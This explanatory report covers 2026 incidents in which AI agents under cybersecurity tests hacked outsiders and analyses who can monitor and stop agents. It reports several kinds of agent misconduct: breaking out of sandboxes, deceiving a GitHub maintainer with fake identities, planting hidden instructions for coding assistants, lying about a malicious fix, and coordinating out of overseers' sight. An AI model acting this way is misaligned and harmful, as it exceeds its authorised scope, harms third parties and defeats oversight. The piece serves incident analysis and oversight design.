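# Who is responsible for keeping autonomous AI agents within limits when one organisation builds them, another tests them and another deploys them

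## Which organisations are involved when an AI agent is tested or used?

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation, was testing whether AI models could break into a simulated computer network. One of the models, Mythos 5 from the American company Anthropic, searched the open internet for a way in and submitted malicious code to a real software project on GitHub, a website where programmers publish and review code. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it then used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

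An AI agent is an AI model that takes many steps by itself, using tools such as a command line, a web browser or online accounts. Several organisations are usually involved between the model's training and the point where its actions affect people. Each controls something different, such as who may use the model or which machines it can access, so keeping an agent within limits depends on how they divide the work.

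### The parties

The developer is the organisation that trains the model and usually controls access to it. Anthropic is the developer of Mythos 5. A tester is a separate organisation that measures what the model can or will do, though developers also test their own models in-house. AISI is a governmental tester with roughly 100 employees and £360 million of public money, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Irregular is a private security company that tests unreleased models, and it refers to the AI laboratories as its "customers" in *Addressing Recent Incidents*.

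A deployer is an organisation or person that uses an agent for its own purposes, such as a business whose agent maintains its software. Platforms are online services on which agents can act, such as GitHub, Hugging Face (which hosts AI models and datasets) and PyPI (the public registry of Python software packages). An outsider is anyone who is affected by an agent but took no part in building, testing or deploying it. The GitHub maintainer was an outsider, as was Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old who warned the maintainer that the submitted code contained malware. SC Media reported that the agent responded by trying to discredit Demir from a second account.

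One organisation can hold several of these roles. AISI was the tester in July, but it also chose the agent's task and ran the agent on its own machines, much as a deployer does. Anthropic is a deployer whenever its staff use its agents internally. Hugging Face is a platform, but it also became an outsider when OpenAI's models broke out of an in-house test and got into Hugging Face's systems, an incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026.

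Two organisations can also share one role in a single test. In the Irregular tests that went wrong, Anthropic supplied a prompt telling its model that it had no internet access, while Irregular supplied the environment, which did have access. Neither company knew this, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) avoids the problem by using "operator" for whoever sets an agent's scope, meaning the systems it may access and the actions it may take in a given task. This is voluntary guidance from the US standards institute and two US security agencies. They wrote it chiefly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, but said the practices may also apply to deployers.

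### How an outside test runs

Outside testers need the developer's permission to test a model. AISI gets its models through voluntary agreements with the large laboratories, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's first Mythos model for safety testing. Later that year, Anthropic withheld a newer version, Mythos 5.1, from AISI until after release. AISI therefore missed the period when a developer can still change its safeguards before launch, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Developers that cooperate can give testers access to much more than the finished model. Anthropic has given government testers prototypes of its safeguards to attack, according to its *Strengthening our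 safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (CAISI is AISI's American counterpart).

Then someone reduces the safeguards, which are the filters and monitoring that a developer adds to a released model to block misuse. The most important filters here are classifiers, which check the model's inputs and outputs in real time and block things like malware writing. The developer has to allow the change, but someone else can make it. AISI, as a trusted partner, switches the classifiers off itself.

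Testers want access to models with reduced safeguards because filters can hide what a model is able to do. If a model fails a hacking task with its classifiers on, the tester cannot tell whether it lacks the skill or the classifier stopped it. The developer needs to know this to decide how strong the safeguards should be. Filters also may not hold against a determined attacker. An AISI team told The New York Times that it had got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and extracted hacking tips. Switching off classifiers leaves the model's own training in place. Anthropic wrote that the models in the Irregular tests still had their safety training, unlike the "helpful-only" versions it uses in some other tests.

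The agent is then given a task, which for hacking ability is often a capture-the-flag exercise, a format that human security experts also train on. The agent receives a fictional scenario and learns that a piece of secret information, the flag, is on another machine in the network. It has to break in and retrieve the flag by any method it can find. Scoring is easy because the agent either retrieves the flag or does not. AISI's July exercise consisted of three connected simulated environments with a flag at the end. Irregular built an exercise to test whether a model could help a dishonest employee of a medium-sized company access sensitive data.

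These tests deliberately let the agent choose its method, which creates a hazard. Anthropic observed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that such tests reward persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles. An agent that cannot reach its target by the intended route will often look for another.

The task text should therefore also set the scope. Security teams already do this for penetration tests, in which an organisation hires people to attack its own systems. They define the targets, list the excluded systems and agree on when to stop, according to the SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. The tester usually writes the scope, though in the Irregular case part of the instructions came from Anthropic. AISI's prompt in July listed the networks that the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that they were not.

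The tester also builds the sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions away from other systems. AISI ran its agents in virtual machines separated from the rest of its infrastructure, and no agent tried to break out. Anthropic now asks its testers to use a sandbox whose only outside connection, by default, is to the interface for querying the model. The model stays with the developer, while its actions take place on the tester's machines.

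Whether to give the sandbox internet access is a harder choice. AISI did so in July so that agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. Irregular similarly argues that real attackers use the internet and that some scenarios are too unrealistic to be worth running without it. But turning off safeguards and allowing internet access removes two protections at once. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents in this configuration attacked real targets. AISI conceded that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and had not revisited that judgment quickly enough. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI now requires a positive justification for internet access, and it resumed most of its testing around 1 October 2026 after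 tightening its network controls and adding live monitoring.

The tester then runs the exercise many times, because an agent does not act the same way twice and the settings vary from run to run. Before a release, Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations on the new model and at least one older model for comparison. AISI's July exercise was smaller, with 122 runs across seven models. Each run leaves a transcript, a record of the agent's reasoning, actions and results. People or other programs read some of the transcripts, but there are too many for anyone to read them all closely.

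Finally, the tester reports to the developer. The head of the AISI team that attacks safeguards told The New York Times that companies try to fix what the team finds and then report back. AISI also publishes findings, and released its assessment of the first Mythos model six days after Anthropic announced the model. AISI argued in 2024 that state testers can draw on national-security information, which private testers cannot.

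Ordinary use involves fewer parties than testing. A deployer takes a released model with its safeguards on, sets the task and gives the agent the accounts it needs. But under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), qualified security professionals can get models with reduced classifiers for their own work, so a deployer may now have access similar to a tester's.

### Stated and enforced boundaries

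A boundary is a limit on an agent. Some boundaries exist only in words, like an instruction in the prompt or a rule in a platform's terms of service. GitHub's terms forbade some of what the agents did in July. Other boundaries are technical and work whether or not the agent follows instructions, such as a network that blocks every address not on an approved list. NIST, NSA and CISA treat the two kinds as separate jobs. They advise organisations to give agents clear written instructions about scope, and also to restrict their network access and build a way to shut them down fast.

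In AISI's test, the prompt did not explain how the agents could and could not use the open internet, and no technical barrier made up for the omission. According to OpenAI (2026), whose GPT-5.6 Sol model also took unsanctioned actions in the test, AISI identified the missing instructions as a possible cause. AISI had not thought such instructions necessary for models with alignment training, which is training to make a model act as people intend. It was therefore relying on the developer's training to cover what its prompt left out.

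Irregular's tests had a different fault. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic now asks testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). A false description is worse here than saying nothing, because an agent that believes it is offline has a reason to treat every real system it reaches as part of the simulation, as Anthropic's models mostly did.

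Better-worded instructions may not be enough. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the GitHub episode in simulation and found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers. The Indian Express described one variation in which the researchers edited the model's summary of its work so far to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The rate of attacks did not fall. The edit did not forbid anything, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would treat an explicit ban. Still, AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

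Technical barriers also fail. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in their isolated environment. But a barrier at least makes the organisation that built it responsible for keeping the agent within limits, whereas an instruction relies on the agent to follow it.

### Three meanings of responsibility

Responsibility for an AI agent can mean three things. An organisation may have the capacity to prevent harm, a duty to try to prevent it (by law, by contract or by its own promise), or accountability, which means having to explain, repair or pay for what the agent did. An organisation can have one of these without the others, and in the GitHub case different organisations held them.

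At the decisive moment, the project's maintainer could refuse the malicious code and did, but had no duty to AISI or Anthropic to be so careful. If anyone had a duty to contain the test, it was AISI, which ran the agent and opened the connection. AISI accepted this in practice when it listed the open internet access and the lack of purpose-built monitoring among the causes and undertook to fix both. Whether the law also obliged it to contain the test is a separate matter. Anthropic had not run the test, but it was partly accountable and had to explain why its model behaved as it did. It named two failings, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and noted that the design of the tests had contributed.

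The division is only approximate. AISI also had a great deal of capacity, more than the maintainer for most of the episode, and it did much of the explaining and repairing, including working with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind. Anthropic had capacity earlier, when it trained the model and agreed to access with reduced safeguards.

After the Irregular incidents, Anthropic announced that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a commitment to prevent another incident, but it does not settle what Anthropic or Irregular owed to the three organisations whose systems the models had entered.

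Governments have not settled the division of responsibility either. In November 2026 the US standards institute, NIST, published *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, the findings of a workshop with more than 400 participants. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's current term for AI. The report leaves clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users to future work, and does not include testers or outsiders in that list.

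## What happened when tests reached outsiders' systems in 2026?

Between January and July 2026, AI agents under test repeatedly broke into, or tried to break into, the systems of people and companies that had nothing to do with the tests. Agents in the tests that Irregular built had internet access by mistake, while AISI gave its agents access on purpose. OpenAI ran its own test behind a barrier, and its models got through it to reach the internet.

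### Irregular's tests

Models from four developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google) reached outsiders through the open connection in Irregular's tests.

Anthropic has published the most detail. In July it reported that its models had entered three organisations' systems in six of the 141,006 runs it had reviewed. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, that the July search had missed. The total is now seven runs by four of its Claude models. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

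Four of the seven runs hit the same real company. Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name in the chat application of an invented business. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the agent took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without finding the name. It then searched more widely and found a real company with almost the same name as the invented one. It downloaded user records and chat histories and deleted a user's account, and it lost access only when the company's server stopped responding. In July, Anthropic called this the most serious impact it had found.

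Mythos 5 affected the most systems. To try to reach its fictional target, it set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, and spent most of a session of nearly 1,900 actions trying to get an account there. It even looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the phone number it needed to create one. After it published the package, 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages on isolated machines to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked login credentials, which the agent used to get into that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. The run timed out while the agent was preparing another package.

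An internal research model lost its target halfway through a test because the environment automatically shut the target machine down after 24 hours. The model scanned roughly 9,000 targets to find a replacement and got into one real company's systems, where it downloaded files and left a script for controlling the machine remotely. It stopped after it recognised the company's name.

In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but the command did not work. It tried seven more times, and between attempts it got into a third party's machine, collected credentials, changed settings and read one person's personal information.

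According to OpenAI, one of its models attacked a real website whose domain matched the name of its fictional target, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had exploited a vulnerability in an outside service. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), which cited The Information, the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and it altered the internal environment of the company it entered.

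Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May during a test by the cybersecurity firm Irregular. One company had the same name as the fictional target, and Gemini guessed a password to get in, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. In the other two cases, Gemini searched the web for the target's name and found other companies' credentials in public repositories.

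Some of these break-ins probably hit the same victim. Irregular wrote that the incident with the clashing name involved several of its customers. Opus 4.7 also found accounts with names like "ctf@example.com" already in the company's system, and Anthropic suspects that other AI agents left them. Each developer could review only its own models' runs, but Irregular ran tests for all of them, so it was best placed to notice whether models from different developers were attacking the same outsider.

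Incidents like these were rare. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run, and Anthropic's July figures give a rate of about 1 in 23,500. But most runs never came near a real target, so neither figure measures how often an agent attacks once it has found one.

### AISI's test

AISI's July exercise gives a better idea of that, because every agent had a working internet connection from the start. AISI counted 19 actions outside the test's scope, in 10 of its 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 combined runs.

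Most of the 19 actions were part of the campaign to get malicious code into a GitHub project. The agent invented reviewers, emailed both maintainers under false names, and hid instructions in a bug report to hijack any AI coding assistant that read it. After a GitHub user posted a public warning, the agent denied any wrongdoing and replaced the code with a new malicious version while claiming to have fixed an honest mistake, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

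The agent wrote in its reasoning that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but it still seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise.

AISI found no resulting harm, and Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported the same. That is true if harm means stolen data or damaged systems, but the agent briefly gained access to an isolated environment in which a wary member of the public had opened its code. It also lied to volunteers and took up their time. AISI acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being careful.

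The agents also helped each other. One left public messages on GitHub for other agents attempting the same exercise, along with accounts they could reuse, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol picked up a GitHub access token that an agent running another developer's model had left in public view. Neither developer could have found this by testing its own model alone, and AISI was the only organisation running both models.

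### OpenAI's own test

No outside tester took part in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said in its first statement that the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and that it had reduced their tendency to refuse hacking requests. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the models attacked OpenAI's internal research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face. Willison describes this as an attempt to cheat by getting the answers to the test the models were taking.

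The number of agents and their cooperation set this incident apart from the others. Two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on a message board nobody had approved. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. In Anthropic's incidents, each agent worked alone.

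Another outsider was a customer of Modal, a company that provides computing sandboxes. The customer had left open a service that let anyone on the internet run code in its sandboxes, and the agents used it as a base for the attack. Modal's chief technology officer said the company's own platform had not been compromised.

This may not have been purely a test. OpenAI calls it an evaluation, but Willison suspects that at least some of the models were still in training, because OpenAI's timeline begins with a training run in May and mentions a reward signal, which is used in training. The distinction affects who is responsible, because a training run has no outside tester to share the blame.

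### A near miss

In August, the American firm Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had bypassed its sandbox, reached GitHub and obtained information from outside the sandbox (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say*).

The fault resembles Irregular's, since Frontier Security had not meant to allow internet access. But the OECD's incident database entry, *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), records no direct harm, so the case counts as a near miss and does not appear in the table below.

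Anyone can download Kimi K3, so Moonshot had no say over who tested it or how. AISI and Frontier Security also disagreed about the testing software, a free tool called Inspect that AISI publishes. eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* reports that AISI rejected Frontier Security's account and said that users are responsible for configuring the tool.

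In August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

### The cases compared

| Developer | Tester | Intended network access | Actual network access | Who wrote the prompt | Outsiders affected | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (four Claude models) | Irregular | None | Open by mistake | Anthropic stated that there was no internet access; Irregular chose the target's name | Three organisations, plus a third party in January; 15 systems ran the malicious package | Anthropic, reviewing old transcripts; PyPI had already removed the package |
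| OpenAI | Irregular | None | Open by mistake | Irregular chose the target's name | The owner of one website | Irregular told OpenAI, two days after hearing from Anthropic |
| Meta (Muse Spark 1.1) | Irregular | None | Open by mistake | Irregular set the scenario | One unnamed company | Irregular told the affected developers in late July |
| Google (Gemini) | Irregular | None | Open by mistake | Irregular set the scenario | Three unnamed companies | Irregular told the affected developers in late July |
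| Anthropic (Mythos 5) and OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Sol) | AISI | Open, for downloading tools | Open | AISI | The maintainers and users of a GitHub project; one person's sandbox | A GitHub user spotted the malware; AISI's security monitoring traced unusual traffic to its own agents |
| OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Sol and unreleased models) | OpenAI itself | Isolated, apart from a channel for software packages | Open after the agents broke out | OpenAI | Hugging Face; a Modal customer | Hugging Face went public on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July |

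By the end of July, Anthropic had made contact with two of the three companies whose systems its models had broken into, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic found the Irregular incidents by searching its own records after OpenAI's disclosure, in one case seven months after the event.

### Who left the connection open?

Accounts of the same open internet connection assign blame differently. In July, Anthropic attributed it to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) later wrote that Irregular had given the models internet access because of a "misunderstanding", without mentioning Anthropic's part in it. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", while OpenAI wrote of a misconfiguration in the testing environment and named nobody. By September, Anthropic was placing the error in "a third-party evaluation environment".

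Irregular could have misconfigured the network by itself, but a misunderstanding would also have involved its customers. Four customers met the same fault, which suggests that most of the problem was on Irregular's side, because four developers are unlikely to have misunderstood the same set-up independently. Irregular might, though, have described the set-up poorly to all four. It wrote that it had made internet access available unintentionally, and promised a clearer process for agreeing each test's set-up with its customers "to prevent future misunderstandings".

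Anthropic also accepted that either company could have caught the error. Checking every route to the internet beforehand or watching the logs during the tests would have helped, but neither company did enough checking or monitoring.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* appears to conflict with Anthropic's account of how many scenarios were involved. Irregular wrote that the issue came from "a single evaluation scenario" and that later disclosures by other companies were not materially separate incidents. It called Meta's case the "exact same" issue that Anthropic had disclosed. But Anthropic wrote that each of its July incidents involved a different fictional scenario, and that the January one involved yet another.

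Irregular's description fits the name clash well, but not the PyPI package or the scan of 9,000 targets, neither of which involved a clashing name. The open connection was the common cause of Anthropic's four incidents, and it affected more than one scenario.

### The clashing name

Irregular chose the fictional company's name, which nobody disputes. It attributes the clash with a real domain to "human oversight". Its engineers normally check that an invented name does not match a real company or website, but this domain was not widely known and the initial review missed it. Irregular added that people keep registering new domains, so a name that is safe when a test is built can clash later. It now plans to repeat the check before each run.

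Anthropic said only that its partner had chosen the name. OpenAI wrote that the name "unintentionally coincided with a real domain" but did not say who had chosen it. Hindustan Times wrote that the fictional company "happened to have the same name" as a real one, which makes the clash sound like bad luck. Irregular identified a check that failed, which makes its account the most useful of the four and the least flattering to Irregular.

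Irregular was less forthcoming about the victim. It mostly refers to a "domain" and says most leading models could easily exploit it because it lacked several common security practices. Anthropic's transcripts describe a working company with 433 user accounts. The company's weak security made the break-in easy but does not make the company responsible for a test it knew nothing about.

Irregular and Anthropic also describe the instructions differently. Irregular wrote that the instructions included the target's addresses inside the simulated network, and that nobody had told the models to go outside it. Anthropic wrote that none of the prompts stated which systems were in scope or limited where the model could look. Both accounts can be true, because telling an agent where its target is does not forbid it from looking elsewhere.

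The name clash also cannot explain the incident by itself. The fictional company could have shared a real one's name harmlessly if the network had been sealed. Even if the name had been unique, Opus 4.7 might still have found somewhere else to go on an open network, as the research model did.

### Impossible tasks

In most of these incidents, the agent went outside its scope after it could no longer complete the task as intended. The research model's target had shut down, Opus 4.6 had broken its target, and Opus 4.7 had taken about 1,800 actions without making progress. In AISI's test, some agents received the wrong instructions and concluded that the only solution lay outside the permitted range. According to a reader's comment on *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026), AISI had sometimes attached the instructions for its older, easier range to the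 newer one.

The same comment quotes AISI's standing instructions to its agents, which included "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work". That instruction is normal when measuring a model's full ability, but combined with a task that looked unsolvable and an open internet connection, it pushed the agent towards behaviour AISI did not want.

For this reason, Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* is only partly right to call the attacks "unprompted". Nobody asked the agents to attack real people, but AISI did ask them to attack, to keep trying and, in some runs, to solve something they had reason to think they could not solve.

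Anthropic resumed the research model's run from two different points, with new instructions saying that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. From the point where the model discovered that its target was gone, it gave up within four turns every time. From a later point, when it was already debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of cases. A working way to stop, offered early, would probably have prevented the incident. Opus 4.6 had looked for one in January and found it broken, which was Anthropic's fault because its own testing software was misconfigured.

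Impossible tasks are only part of the explanation. AISI noted that in some runs the agents targeted real people even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the exercise properly. Anthropic is not sure that the task in the Mythos 5 incident at Irregular was impossible. It thinks the exercise's designers may have intended the solution to be a malicious package, which would have been harmless in a sealed environment.

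### Anthropic's two readings

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its test. Anthropic had told its models that they were offline, so it was arguably reasonable for them to treat any system they reached as part of the simulation. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and was encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself after identifying its target as real.

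On this reading, the people who set up the test are responsible: Irregular for the open network and the name, and Anthropic for telling its models something untrue and giving them no scope.

In September, Anthropic largely withdrew the judgement. It wrote that it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make strong claims about what Claude believed. It now found two faults in the models themselves. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even when this could do harm.

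The new judgement is based mainly on replays of the incidents. Researchers cut a transcript off at a chosen point, changed something the model had just seen, then ran the model from there many times and counted how often it still took the harmful step.

The replays and related tests suggest that Mythos 5 could recognise real systems. When researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the PyPI run separately, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. In the run itself, the model clearly reached that conclusion three times, in about 1% of its actions. The researchers also paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged the possibility in as many as 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, it almost never acknowledged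 it.

When researchers strengthened the signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it noted that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays, the same as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet reduced the original attack to zero, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to publish its package in 22% of cases.

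Reminders about scope also lost their effect quickly. The model stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope came right before its next action, but in 40% when the reminder had come three turns earlier.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified the company as real but assumed that it had permission. In replays, it went on to interact with the company's site or attack it about 69% of the time. A record showing that the business was years old made almost no difference. A notice in the company's own system that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading pages. An explicit prohibition in the prompt cut it to zero.

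This result supports Anthropic's July interpretation better than its September one. Anthropic could have written a single sentence about scope that would probably have kept Opus 4.7 away from the company, at least if the model saw it at the right moment.

The replays also undermined the most reassuring part of the July report, because they suggest the research model's original stop may have been luck. When researchers re-ran the model from the moment it recognised the real company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. It might have stopped later, since a small chance at every step adds up over a long run, but Anthropic could not tell whether it would have.

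Anthropic acknowledges limits to these experiments. A replay starts by showing the model its own earlier misbehaviour, which may make further misbehaviour more likely. Another Claude model simulated the outside world's responses, and AI graders classified most of the results. Anthropic also used tools that try to read a model's internal state, and found what it calls weak evidence that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down. The comparisons between conditions are more reliable than any single percentage. Grading errors would not easily explain the change between 11% and 88% when conduct did not change.

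Both interpretations also come from Anthropic, whose models misbehaved. The September one carries more weight because a company that sells models would find it easier to blame a configuration error than to admit that a model was reckless. METR is investigating the same incidents independently.

### Who was at fault?

The September reading adds a responsible party without clearing the others. If a model reasons its way past evidence that it is attacking a real company, the developer that trained it has some responsibility for what happens in a tester's environment. Anthropic still believes none of the incidents would have happened if the networks had been sealed as intended, so Irregular's error remains a cause. Anthropic's own prompt also remains a cause.

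Anthropic's account of how it trained Mythos 5 gives a concrete example of the developer's responsibility. Anthropic trained two versions, only one of which practised on exercises that included impossible tasks, where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. The version without this practice scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but staff found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. Anthropic now says that removing the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to Mythos 5's misbehaviour. Irregular and AISI had no part in that decision, and both later ran the resulting model without its usual safeguards.

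AISI's test provides some independent support for blaming the model. Conditions were broadly the same for all seven models, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-scope actions. The comparison is rough, because AISI's prompts varied from run to run and a weaker model might not have got far enough to do harm. Models from other developers also attacked in the simulations that Järviniemi and colleagues ran afterwards. Still, Mythos 5 behaved badly for two different testers, in one test where it was told it was offline and another where it was openly given internet access, so a false prompt cannot account for both.

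In Anthropic's simulation of these exercises, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, two newer models. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the absolute rates are probably too high. The newer models did harm only after correctly stating that the environment was fake.

Irregular, by contrast, argued that the name-clash incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model's capabilities or behaviour, because the site was so easy to break into. That is a fair point about capability, but it is less convincing about behaviour, because different models acted quite differently when faced with the same site. In Anthropic's replays of the moment when Opus 4.7 first found the real company, Opus 4.7 held back about 17% of the time and Mythos 5.1 about 82%.

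One US senator also treated the developer as answerable for how its testers handle its models. In a letter of 7 August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) accepted that a misconfiguration by Irregular had left the internet open to Muse Spark, but it questioned Meta about its sandboxing, its ability to detect anomalies and its process for authorising tests with reduced safeguards.

Google drew the opposite conclusion from its own case. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said that its safety checks had worked as intended because Gemini had stopped each time it recognised that it was in a real company's system, and that Google saw no need to announce the matter. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies* reported that Google did not consider the behaviour misaligned.

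Gemini stopped in all three cases, a better record than Anthropic's. However, Anthropic's research model also stopped once it recognised a real company, but it carried on in most replays. Repeated runs of Gemini from the same moments would show whether it stops reliably. By the time it stopped, Gemini had already entered all three companies' systems by guessing a password or using someone else's credentials.

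## Which organisation can watch and stop an agent while it runs?

Monitoring an agent means noticing that it has left its scope, and enforcement means stopping it. Someone other than the agent has to do both while it runs, because the agent may stop itself too late. The developer, the tester or deployer, and the platform can each do part of both jobs, but each sees a different part of what the agent does.

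### What each party sees and can shut off

The table describes the usual arrangement, in which the model runs on the developer's servers and its actions take place on the tester's or deployer's machines.

| Party | What it sees | What it can shut off | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The text going into and out of the model, including its reasoning and the actions it requests | A single model call, a whole task or the customer's access | Whether an address in that text belongs to a real machine or a simulated one |
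| Tester or deployer | Network traffic, the credentials the agent uses and the commands it runs | The internet connection, the agent's credentials or the machine | Activity inside the model |
| Platform | Accounts and what they do on its service | Those accounts and whatever they have posted | The agent's instructions and scope, and often the fact that it is an agent |

An AI model on a developer's server can only request actions, which it does by producing text. Software on the tester's or deployer's machine carries out each action and sends the result back to the model as more text. Every step of a run therefore passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can stop the agent by refusing the next call to the model or by cancelling the customer's access altogether.

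Someone watching an agent may not be able to tell from the text that anything is wrong. The commands that Opus 4.7 sent to a real company in Irregular's test would have looked much the same if the company had been invented. Anthropic had also not been looking closely. It watched some high-risk tests live, but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It had spent the spring tightening its internal security, and later concluded that this work had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all".

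The tester or deployer is better placed to notice that an agent has left its scope, because it knows the scope and can see where the agent's connections go. AISI's security staff traced the unusual traffic in July to AISI's own agents this way. But most security products are designed to detect attackers coming in, and Irregular notes that few tools exist to protect third parties from an organisation's own agents.

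A platform can remove what an agent publishes without knowing that an AI model published it. PyPI could do this with Mythos 5's malicious package, but removing the package did not stop the agent. If a platform suspends an agent's account, the agent may be able to open a new one.

When each party has only its own records, linking agents to a break-in can take days, as the Hugging Face incident shows. Hugging Face found an intruder and replaced stolen credentials, but did not know whose agents had taken them. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems led its staff to credentials that the agents had collected. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of them and that the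 name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its investigation. OpenAI connected the break-in to the activity in its own systems only after this exchange.

### How hosting changes who can stop the model

When the model stays on the developer's servers, the tester and the developer can each end a run without the other. The tester can cut the agent's connection or switch off its machine, and the developer can stop answering its calls. An agent that breaks out of the tester's sandbox still needs the developer's model for its next step, so the developer can still stop it. Anthropic asks testers to keep model access keys outside the test environment, which makes it harder for an agent to take one and make its own calls.

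A cloud reseller sells access to other companies' models on its own computers, so it handles the text going into and out of the model and can cut off a customer directly. What the developer can see, and how quickly it can stop a run, depends on its agreement with the reseller. The developer's filters must also run on the reseller's systems to protect anyone. A developer that learns of a dangerous run may have to ask the reseller to end it, and the agent can keep acting in the meantime.

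A developer could also give a tester the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run the model, for use on the tester's own machines. The tester would then have the transcripts and network traffic, and only the tester could stop the agent. The developer would see only the records the tester sent it. One safety advantage is that the test network could be closed completely, because the agent would not need a connection to the developer. But the developer would have to trust the tester to protect the weights from thieves, who could run the model without safeguards.

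No one can shut down every copy of a model whose weights are openly downloadable. If Moonshot stopped publishing Kimi K3, existing copies would still work. Whoever runs a copy can also remove the developer's safeguards, so enforcement falls to the person running the agent, the company renting out the computers, and the platforms the agent uses. A hosting company that runs the model for its customers can see the text and refuse calls, much as a developer would.

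Some of the best early-warning tools read a model's internal activity. Open weights let testers build such tools themselves instead of depending on the developer, as testers of closed models do.

### Default-closed networks

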